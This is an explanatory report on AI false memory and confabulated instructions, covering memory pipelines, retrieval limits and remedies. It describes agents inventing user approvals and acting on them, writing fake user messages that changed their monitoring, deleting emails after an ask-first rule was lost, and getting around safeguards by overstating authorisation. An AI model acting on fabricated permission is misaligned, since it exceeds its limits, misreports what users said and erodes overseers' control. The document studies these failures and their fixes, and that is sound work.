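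A model's claim to have read an ordinary article, email or manuscript should be given almost no weight. The same claim about *Hamlet* is very likely true, but it tells the user nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves. A long, exact quotation is much better evidence, as long as the user hasn't already pasted the text into the conversation. Even so, the model may have learned the wording from near-duplicates. If a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for the text, but finding no matches rules out only that exact wording.

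## Claims about instructions that nobody gave

A false memory of an instruction can do more damage than a false memory of a text, because an agent that wrongly treats an action as approved may delete files or spend money.

Suppose an agent deletes a test database and explains that the user told it to, when the user did no such thing. The claim could have arisen in four ways:

- The agent invented the instruction, and nothing like it appears in the conversation.
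- The agent had asked "Shall I delete the test database?", got no answer, and later took its own words for the user's.
- The user had asked it to delete a different database a week earlier, and the agent merged that request with the current task.
- The agent was working from a summary that listed deleting test databases as the user's wish, although the user had only mentioned the idea.

An exact check against the full conversation log will often show whether anyone gave the instruction. But if the log contains both the agent's question and the user's earlier request, it can't show which one the agent relied on. Of the four errors, only merging two requests always involves a near-duplicate.

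A model can also reverse an instruction that it received moments ago. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which the user wrote that one day "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today they needed to escape. The model agreed and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which turned a postponed goal into something to avoid. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none spotted the reversal without help. Bensen was the only rater and changed the prompts along the way. The exchange contains no similar earlier instruction that the model could have confused with this one.

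Sometimes the user makes the false claim and the model goes along with it. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied chats from 2023 and 2024 in which users assumed abilities that the assistant lacked, such as remembering an earlier session. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these chats, and in some it pretended to comply.

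### Approvals that users never typed

In 2026, several users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had treated its own text as their approval. These reports are anecdotes from people who noticed something wrong, so they can't show how often it happens.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes how Claude decided that some typos were intentional, deployed the work, and then insisted that Dwyer had said so. A Reddit user reported that Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed the user had given the order. In a third case, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as permission to save the changes.

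The LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes agents that two people had left to monitor training runs. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote a message labeled as the human's turn, then followed the instructions in it. Some of these messages changed how it did the monitoring. The two people saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that passes text between the user and the model and labels each message with its sender. If the harness labelled Claude's text as the user's, the model would be reading its input correctly and the fault would be entirely in the software. But if the model wrote a fake user message during its own turn, the labels would be right and the model would have disregarded them. Readers then told Dwyer of similar errors with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, so a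 bug in one harness is less likely to explain them all. Some readers had noticed the errors mostly in conversations close to the context limit.

The model could have written such messages itself, because it learned from text that contains both sides of conversations. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also found that models judge who is speaking partly from how a text reads. In the prefill experiment, a model claimed a word that someone else had put in its reply. Here the model seems to have made the opposite mistake and attributed its own words to someone else.

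The two explanations are compatible. A reply in the thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, on the support forum of Cursor, another coding tool, confirms two faults that occurred together. The software sometimes told the model to continue after the model had finished, and the model sometimes copied the labels that mark a user's message into its own output.

A combination of causes is plausible for Claude Code too. One commenter on the LessWrong post described a session in which Claude asked whether to commit some changes. A notice that a background task had finished then arrived where the user's answer would normally have been, followed by a "Yes, please commit" that the user hadn't typed. According to Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from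 acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This is the closest thing to an official explanation. It suggests that the model made up approvals and that the software's notices made this more likely, but it doesn't establish the cause of the earlier reports. That would require the raw text that the model received in each case, including the labels, which screenshots don't show.

Anthropic has also described a different bug, which deleted Claude's earlier reasoning during a task. Anthropic writes that Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", and connects this with reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. An agent in that state might well invent a reason if asked for one, but Anthropic doesn't link the bug to false approvals.

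An agent that acts without permission isn't always making a memory error. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage from Claude Code's standing instructions stating that the user can't answer questions and that asking them will block the work. Milco got the passage from the agent itself, so the quotation may be inaccurate. An agent with such instructions may go ahead because its developer told it to. This would explain why the agent acted, but not why it later claimed that the user had approved.

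Recent figures are hard to find. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely to "hallucinate inputs" than earlier models. It also reports rare cases in which the model got around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Calculating a rate for these cases would require the number of tasks monitored. A model that overstates its permission in order to get past a safeguard may also be deceiving rather than confabulating.

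Near-duplicates may have contributed to the error, because "Shall I commit this progress?" shares most of its words with an instruction to commit it. None of these reports shows that near-duplicates caused it, however. A researcher could test this by rewording the agent's question to share fewer words with the approval and checking whether false approvals become less common.

### Four steps from conversation to action

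A log helps the agent only while the agent can still read it. When a conversation gets too long, the software often replaces it with a summary. In October, Anthropic (2026) extended this to long conversations that users leave idle in two versions of Claude Code. If a conversation has more than 200,000 tokens, the software may summarise it and have the model continue from the summary. Agents that work for weeks also keep notes about their users in a separate store.

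A false record can enter at any of four steps:

- **Write.** A model turns the conversation into notes, and may leave out a condition or add something that nobody said.
- **Store.** Software combines new notes with old ones. It may overwrite a note that is still true or keep one that has expired.
- **Retrieve.** Software selects notes for the current task, often by comparing embeddings. It may return a note about a similar matter and miss the one that applies.
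- **Answer.** The model reads the notes and acts. It may misuse them even if they are correct.

Errors in writing can accumulate. If each update had a 1% chance of corrupting a given note and nothing repaired it, about 17% of notes would be wrong after 18 updates.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in a test based on long conversations to the earliest step that failed. When a system answered a question that the conversation couldn't answer, the earliest failure was in writing to memory 97.7% of the time. When the conversation contained the answer but the system got it wrong, the earliest failure was in retrieval 63.8% of the time. Counting only the earliest failure makes later steps look more reliable than they are, because an error in writing hides any that follow.

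Ha and colleagues also looked for confusion between notes on the same topic. In one of their examples, a store holds a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma and a note that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A question about headaches may bring up the friend's experience without the warning. In 55.6% of the factual errors, a note of the wrong kind displaced the right one. This is evidence of interference, but the notes are much less alike than near-duplicates, and the analysis didn't vary their similarity while keeping everything else the same.

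*MemFail* (2026) tests merging during storage more directly. A user mentions two to five preferences of the same type, such as liking pizza and liking ramen, in separate statements. A later question requires all of them, so a system that treats the second preference as a correction of the first will fail.

### A wrong total without the prices

Seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 cost $46. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) led models to accept that the pens cost $27, so they calculated a total of $55. Kwon then replaced the conversation with a short note and told the models where the mistake was, without giving the right answer.

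If the note kept the prices, the model could recalculate the total. If it kept only the wrong total, the correction was useless because the model had no prices to work from. For four of the eight models, this lossy memory was worse than none, since they confidently repeated the wrong total but abstained when they had no note. The other four, which included the OpenAI and Anthropic models, abstained in both cases.

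The models stopped abstaining when the output format required a value. They then gave the old wrong total 72% to 100% of the time with the lossy note, compared with 0% when the note was empty. A model with an empty note has no way of knowing the old wrong total, so the difference is less dramatic than it looks. Still, many software tools require a value in every field, and an agent using them may act on an old mistake.

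Kwon found the same pattern on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. After a correction, models of all sizes recovered the right action at most 14% of the time with lossy notes, compared with 60% to 100% of the time with notes of the same length that kept the underlying details. In the arithmetic test, adding neutral text to the lossy note made no difference, so the note's length wasn't the problem.

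The missing prices were enough to cause the arithmetic errors. Near-duplicates can't explain them, because each note concerned a single problem and contained nothing similar to confuse it with. A note that a user approved a change also lacks needed detail if it leaves out what the user wrote, because the agent can't check what the approval covered.

### Hearsay turned into fact

A note can also be more certain than the remark it came from. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. In all ten trials, both products recorded as fact that Alice was an administrator. A simple store that kept the original wording never did so.

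Kwon tested the effect of wording by giving five models different versions of the false claim and having them decide on requests for access. Alice was only allowed to view files. When the note stated without qualification that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Naming a user as the source reduced this to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but made almost no difference to the others. When the note included the word "probably", the two Claude models granted none of the requests and the other three granted 24% to 40%. How certain the note sounded therefore strongly affected the models' decisions, while its stated source had little effect on most of them. A person with poor source monitoring makes a similar mistake, but here the memory product had removed the cue that would have helped.

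The same error can occur when nobody lies. Kwon also wrote sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. If the change came up in the session, both products updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened elsewhere, the old note stayed in place, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No memory system could have recorded a change it never received, but a note that kept the original uncertainty would have given the agent a reason to check.

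These are small, hand-built scenarios, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice. The writing step replaced "Alice is probably an administrator" with its near-duplicate, "Alice is an administrator." The store never held both versions, so the scenarios also don't show confusion between near-duplicates.

### Guesses about users

Some notes aren't based on any remark. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for personalised text, such as a dating profile. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the facts supported each claim in the text, and found 35% to 49% of claims unsupported, depending on the model. On a sample of 400 claims, a human rater agreed with the judge 95% of the time about which were unsupported.

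The unsupported share was 27% when models suggested a birthday gift but 59% when they described the user's apartment, which they could hardly do without making something up. An invented apartment is therefore not a false memory unless the system saves the description and later treats it as something the user said.

Sun and colleagues tested what happens to saved guesses by having models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models added guesses at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier ones. Two other models removed 70% to 82%. This was a pilot with only two invented users. The prompt also told the models to preserve earlier entries, so the low removal rates may simply show that the models followed instructions.

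*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that Lita, a companion agent in actual use, stored 402 observations about the people it talked to. Each observation started with a confidence of 0.3, which was supposed to change as evidence came in but never did. The system never flagged a contradiction. About three quarters of the observations had disappeared by the end of the study, but none was revised.

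The cause was a simple test that treated two notes as concerning the same thing only if they shared at least three words. "Enjoys jazz" and "often listens to jazz records" share only one, so the second would not count as support for the first. Lita therefore failed to connect notes that belonged together, which is the opposite of merging.

Sun and colleagues' results give the similarity view slightly more support. Models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype (45%) than about people who defied one (37%), which suggests that the models partly filled gaps with what is typical of similar people. But the judge classified only about 11% of all claims as stereotypes, compared with 31% that had no basis in the facts, and the study didn't test near-duplicates.

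### Suggestions stored as the user's wishes

An agent can also mistake its own suggestion for an instruction from the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of conversation histories in which the assistant proposed, for example, to decline all future sales pitches. The user accepted the proposal in one history and ignored it in the other. When a sales pitch arrived weeks later, the agent was supposed to decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

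Across four models and four memory systems, the best combination got both cases right in only 23% of the pairs. An agent can fail a pair by being too cautious or too bold, so a low score doesn't mean that agents carried out most of the ignored proposals. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash carried out ignored proposals 26% of the time with mem0 and 34% of the time with MemOS.

The stored notes are clearer evidence of false memory. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals that these agents kept in memory, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. With Qwen, turning memory on increased how often the agents carried out ignored proposals by 14 and 11 percentage points.

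Agents that could read the full conversation did no better than those working from notes, with 3% to 14% of pairs correct, so faulty notes aren't the whole explanation. In 71% of their errors, the information needed for the right decision was available. Telling DeepSeek's model whether the user had accepted raised its score from 4% to 43%, or from 7% to 73% when it reasoned first. As with the near-duplicates in the N-back task, much of the failure was in using information the models already had.

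The agents may also have taken silence as consent, as people often do. Chen and colleagues examined a set of real chats and found that users implicitly accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals and gave no response to 24%. An agent that proceeds after silence may thus have remembered the conversation correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which is easier to excuse than storing the proposal as the user's own wish.

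The accepted and ignored histories were near-duplicates, but an agent saw only one at a time, so it couldn't have confused the two. The study doesn't test whether agents mix up similar proposals within one history.

### Permissions that no longer hold

Notes can lose restrictions as well as add permissions. When software condensed an email agent's context in February 2026, the agent's instructions to ask before acting disappeared, and it then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this case and measures how often ordinary note-taking creates false permissions.

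In one scenario, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, up to $6,000. A later message narrows the permission to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot change permissions, lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that writes the notes adds refreshments to the permission, and a second model, which sees only the notes, places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

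Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as note-writers and two as agents in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Some writers read the whole history at once. Others received it in instalments and saw only their previous notes and the newest messages. The table shows how often the agents carried out unauthorised requests.

| How the writer made the notes | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
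|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the whole history | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Free text, in instalments | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Structured fields, from the whole history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Structured fields, in instalments | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| The same, with an instruction about permissions | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% |

Errors in the notes caused nearly all these actions. When structured notes contained a false permission, the second model acted on it 99.0% of the time. When the researchers corrected the notes and changed nothing else, it took the action in 1 of 390 trials. Both acting models had perfect scores with accurate notes, so a more careful model at the last step would have had little basis for catching the error. The cases are synthetic, however, and the researchers refined them to include difficult examples, so real agents may make such errors less often.

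The writer recorded false permissions much more often when later messages repeated an outdated permission. In procurement histories that were otherwise identical, it did so for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. Going from two repetitions to four therefore didn't raise the rate further.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that near-duplicates cause false instructions. An outdated permission and its replacement may differ only in whether they include coffee, and errors rose when the outdated version came up again. But the writer may have treated each repetition as a new decision, without confusing it with anything. Writers that read the whole history saw the same similar statements and made few errors, so similarity alone isn't enough to cause them. Missing history can't be the whole explanation either, because showing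 the instalment writers the six most similar earlier messages didn't help. A better test would compare repeating an outdated version of the same permission with repeating an unrelated outdated permission equally often.

The writers also inferred permissions from the agents' own actions. If a log entry showed that an agent had placed or declined an order, the writer took it as evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. When the researchers added a log of these actions to the history, the writers created 171 permissions that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the added messages had no content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was a drop in the number of legitimate requests the agents carried out.

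Telling the writer to record only permissions that an authorised person had granted reduced unauthorised actions by about two thirds in procurement and three quarters in finance, with no loss of legitimate actions. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled unauthorised actions. Most errors there began when the writer tried to record a genuine change in a form that the software rejected, which left the old permission in place. The instruction made these failed updates about 1.7 times as common, and Cerruti and colleagues couldn't determine why.

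## What reduces false recall, and at what cost

Most remedies for false recall address one cause and make something else worse. For example, telling note-writers to record only genuine permissions helped in procurement but backfired in cybersecurity. Other remedies are easier to judge alongside the explanation they address, since better search won't stop a model from guessing, and rewarding caution won't help it tell two similar doses apart.

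### Searching by words as well as by meaning

One remedy for errors caused by nearly identical embeddings is keyword search, which scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rarer words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. A query word that isn't in the document adds nothing to the score, so a search for "sleep" gives the SLEEP list a zero, however many related words are on it. This is why BM25 made no lure errors in the tests by Barman and colleagues, while embedding search accepted 58% of the lures.

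The same rule makes keyword search miss paraphrases. The SLEEP list would also score zero on a search for "insomnia", even though it is relevant. BM25 and embedding search agreed on only 15.5% of queries, and Barman and colleagues conclude that BM25 avoided interference by sacrificing usefulness. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures agreement with embedding search rather than accuracy, and keyword search may have been right in some of the cases where the two disagreed.

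Padding each embedding with zeros, from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, did not reduce forgetting, since the extra numbers carry no information. Forcing all the embeddings to lie at right angles to one another removed the interference completely, but the search then found the correct nearest neighbour 0% of the time, because it relies on similarity between embeddings.

### What a single embedding cannot do

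The lure theorem concerns words that lie among the studied ones. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a different limit, on how many combinations of documents an embedding search can return. Suppose a database holds $n$ documents, and every possible group of $k$ documents should be the top result for some query. Documents and queries are embeddings of length 1 with $d$ numbers each, and the right documents must outscore all others by at least $2\gamma$. Then

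$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different groups must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, whose volume is $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times that of a small one. Each group needs its own query, so there can be at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ groups.

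With $\gamma=0.1$ and 1,000 documents, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the formula requires at least 6 dimensions. For groups of 100 from a million documents, it requires at least 425. Many embeddings have between 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions, so the theorem alone rules out little. The required number of dimensions also depends on the margin. If any lead is enough and the arithmetic is exact, about $2k$ dimensions suffice for any number of documents.

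Real embedding models fail long before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people do. The best model with one embedding per document found only 18.9% of the right people in its top 100 results. A model with one embedding per token found 54.8%, and BM25 found 93.6%.

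A smaller version of the test has 46 people. Embeddings fitted directly to the answers can solve it with twelve dimensions, yet models with up to 4,096 dimensions put at most 54% of the right people in their top two results. The theorem can't explain this gap. The models' unfamiliarity with the material can't explain much of it either, because training a model on similar questions barely improved its score on the full test.

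BM25 did well because the queries used the same words as the descriptions. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while the score of a Qwen embedding model fell by 39%. Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results, so that each covers some of the other's failures.

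A hybrid retriever still returns near-duplicates. A reranker chooses among them by reading the query together with each candidate. Reading them together helps because an embedding summarises a document before the query is known, so it may omit the one detail the query depends on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

Reranking a million documents with a large model for every question would take too much computing time. A faster search therefore picks perhaps 50 candidates first, and the reranker can't recover a document that this search missed. Barman and colleagues argue that a hybrid of keyword and embedding search makes interference rarer without removing it, since the embedding search remains as prone to interference as before. That seems right, but neither they nor Weller and colleagues tested such a hybrid, so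 the size of the benefit for near-duplicates is unknown.

Developers can also remove near-duplicates before the model reads the context. This worked for the long logs of changes, where models answered every question once they received only the final state. But a filter that drops items with nearly identical embeddings could treat "the dose is 40 mg" and "the dose is 400 mg" as copies and keep the wrong one. Deleting by field and date is safer, for example by removing every earlier dose for the same patient and drug, but it destroys the history, which is a problem if someone later asks what the patient was taking in March.

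### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to remember rare facts if it can look them up. Legal research tools work this way, but they still had hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the preprint of that article, tested tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Westlaw on more than 200 legal queries, with the answers checked by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

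The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or cites a source for a claim the source doesn't support. Retrieval does little to prevent the second kind, because a tool can find a real case, link to it correctly and still misreport what the court held. The companies have had more than two years to improve their products, so the rates are a poor guide to the current versions, but the way the tools failed is still relevant.

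General-purpose models with web search had a similar problem in 2026 tests by Rao and Callison-Burch. The models searched for 97% of the references but still got about a sixth of the details wrong. Gemini made the fewest errors, although it typically retrieved 8 sources per reference and GPT-5 retrieved 50. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory, but they concede that the search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail or reconstructed it.

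Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, separated finding a record from writing it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 104 vague descriptions of computer-science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and had to produce a full reference for each. In one condition it had only web search. In the other two it could search DBLP, a large bibliography of computer science. The model wrote out the reference itself in one of these, while in the other, software copied the record straight into a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

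| Result | Web search only | DBLP, written by the model | DBLP, copied by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". With the DBLP record in its context, it left out many details but never got one wrong. This fits the word-list tests, in which models made far fewer errors while the list was still in their context.

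The 82.7% slightly overstates the tool's accuracy because the answer key also came from DBLP, so a copied record was bound to match whenever the model had picked the right paper. Access to DBLP did help the model find the right paper more often, for about 83% of the descriptions, up from 51% with web search alone. But almost all of the gain came from fewer failed searches, and the model still returned the wrong paper nearly as often as before. A description like "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers, and the only real remedy is to ask the user which one they meant.

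### An exact check from start to finish

Copying works when a record is available before the model writes. Once the model has already written a reference, someone has to compare it with the record. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for a well-known conference paper:

| Field | Model's reference | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks | The same | Match |
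| Authors | Julian McAuley, Jure Leskovec | Julian J. McAuley, Jure Leskovec | Match, ignoring the initial |
| Year | 2012 | 2012 | Match |
| Venue | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems 25 | The same | Match |
| Pages | 539–547 | 548–556 | Different |

To check a reference, the software fetches the record for its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper, or searches for the title if there is no DOI. It compares the titles first, because if they differ, the other fields belong to different papers. Here the titles match, so the software compares the other fields after standardizing capital letters, accents and initials. Only the pages differ, and the software replaces them with 548–556. A reader would be unlikely to notice the invented range, because it has the right length and starts only nine pages too early.

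In a second example, the reference has to be rejected. Someone asks GPT-5 for "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy", a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* whose first author is Yamashita. GPT-5 returns "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", a real paper from the same year by the same first author, in the *International Journal of Urology*. This is an intrusion, and a careless check would miss it because the DOI in GPT-5's reference would lead to the record of the second paper, and the details would match.

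The software therefore has to compare the result with the title the user requested. Ignoring small words such as "of" and "after", the two titles share 2 of their 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.18. The tool Rao and Callison-Burch built has a cutoff of 0.3, so if it checked against the requested title, it would reject the reference and search again.

That tool, called clibib, fetches records from publishers and bibliographic databases. In the version that worked best, a model first wrote a reference using web search, then received the database record and instructions to correct its entry. The share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the correction introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, look up the record and write the reference in a single process, that error rate was 4.8%.

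As the procedure is written, the lookup in the better version started from the benchmark's own link or DOI for the paper, which a user who knows only the title wouldn't have. The instructions also told the model to keep its own entry if the titles didn't match. This protects a correct reference from a bad lookup, but it also protects a reference to the wrong paper. The procedure fully corrected 58% of the references with one or two wrong details, but it corrected only 2 of the 14 that described another paper altogether.

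Some papers aren't in the databases. When GPT-5 and Claude called the tool themselves, 11% of lookups found nothing (15% for recent papers). A failed lookup is therefore a reason to search by hand, not proof that the model invented the paper. A successful lookup confirms that the paper exists and that its details are right, but someone still has to read the paper to check whether it supports the claim.

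### Flagging inventions as the model writes

A database is no help for most of what a model writes, so researchers have tried to read the model's own signs of trouble. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. They had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported. The simplest probe computes

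$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $h_i$ is the model's internal activity at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A stronger version also adds a small adapter to the model.

Given a random invented item and a random real one from Llama-3.3-70B's long answers, the simple probe scored the invented item higher 87% of the time, and the version with an adapter did so 90% of the time. Semantic entropy, a method Farquhar and colleagues developed that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, did so 71% of the time.

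At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real items, the better probe catches 72% of the invented ones. About three quarters of its flags will be correct if 30% of the items are invented, but only about 28% will be if 5% are invented, and users may then soon stop looking at the flags. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be errors in Claude's labels. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items.

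These probes don't confirm the monitoring view, even though they find a warning that the model didn't act on. A probe attached to one model works almost as well on text that another model wrote, typically losing only 2 to 4 percentage points. The reading model has no access to the writing model's familiarity signal, so the probe must be picking up either the reading model's own knowledge of the facts or, like Naser's text-only classifier, the look of invented details. The probes also focus on single items, so they can miss a false link between two real ones, such as when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people.

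### Asking again

Repeated questioning requires no access to the model's internals. Its crudest form is asking the model whether its own sentence is true. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models change one fact in a true sentence, such as a musician's country, and then judge both versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, caught 22% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned first.

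Part of that gain came from the model flagging sentences as false more readily. The published precision implies that false alarms on true sentences rose from about 4% to 11%. Sensitivity also improved, with d′ rising from about 1.0 to 1.4, so reasoning did help the model use its stored knowledge. But the models had been asked to produce these errors, and errors they make without being asked may be harder for them to catch.

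Comparing separate answers works better for citations. Naser found that when at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues, cited by Szeider, asked indirect questions about a reference and checked whether the answers agreed. This reduced the share of accepted references that were false by 20% to 30%.

Requiring agreement takes more computing time, and it filters out many of the obscure but real papers that a researcher would most like to find, because a work that three models all recall is likely to be famous. It also misses any error that a model repeats every time, such as "isolationism" for "unilateralism".

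### Labels that record who said what

A provenance label that gives the speaker, the date and the original message is the equivalent of a DOI for notes about past conversations. Suppose an agent's notes include "delete the test database". If the label shows that the assistant proposed this and the user never replied, software can block the deletion without relying on the model's memory.

The closest test of such labels is MemGuard, a system by Ha and colleagues that sorts notes by kind rather than by speaker. It marks each note as a fact, an event or a rule, dates it, and stores the three kinds separately so that one can't overwrite another. On HaluMem, a test of memory systems, it scored 89.5% for avoiding hallucination, a reported gain of 28%, and 71.5% for updating notes correctly. MemGuard also rereads the conversation for anything it missed and links related notes, so the gain can't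 be attributed to the labels alone.

A model writes these labels and can get them wrong, and it may also ignore a correct one. In Kwon's experiments, naming a user as the source of a false claim made almost no difference to most models' decisions. That is a good reason to have software enforce the labels, at least for deletions and payments. But the agent will then stop more often to ask for approval, including for actions the user had already approved but the label failed to record.

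### Paying for abstention in right answers

These warnings don't help if the model guesses anyway. The simplest fix is to stop the answer whenever a probe's score gets too high. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, or at most 24 correct answers per 100 questions. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers reasonably call this impractical for real use.

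Training can achieve a better trade-off between right answers lost and wrong answers avoided. The best evidence comes from comparing released models, which isn't an experiment but gives a rough estimate. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's factual test, Gemini 4 Carbon gives 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5 but also about 12 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade for almost anyone.

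Further caution loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Moving from Carbon to Gemini 4 Argon loses another 10 right answers and avoids only 2.5 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. A doctor checking a dose might accept that tradeoff, but someone settling an argument about a film probably wouldn't. The models differ in what they know as well as in how cautious they are, so making a single model more cautious could lose more or fewer right answers for each wrong one avoided.

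Grading that penalises wrong answers lets a developer choose a point on this scale, but improving the trade-off requires a model that is better at detecting which of its answers are wrong. Training a model to do this may also make it express uncertainty more often. Obeso and colleagues noticed this in some models they had trained to detect invented items, although they describe the observation as anecdotal.

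### What developers ask models to say

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to express uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, was released in May 2024 and ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It told models to use words such as "I don't know" when they had no leading guess, and to begin with "I think" or "It might be" when their guess was uncertain. This ranking conflicts with the usual tests because they give a wrong answer the same score as no answer.

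Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The instructions Anthropic published for its Claude apps in 2024 were more concrete. They told Claude to warn that it might hallucinate if a question concerned something unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. They also told it to ask users to double-check any papers or books it cited without being able to search.

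The older rule, which covers obscure topics and citations, has an advantage over a general request to admit doubt because it depends on the kind of question, which a model can usually identify. In the tip-of-the-tongue experiments, models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a model told to say when it is unsure may often fail to do so. An equivalent rule for agents would require any sentence beginning "you told me to" to quote the user's message or say that the agent can't find one.
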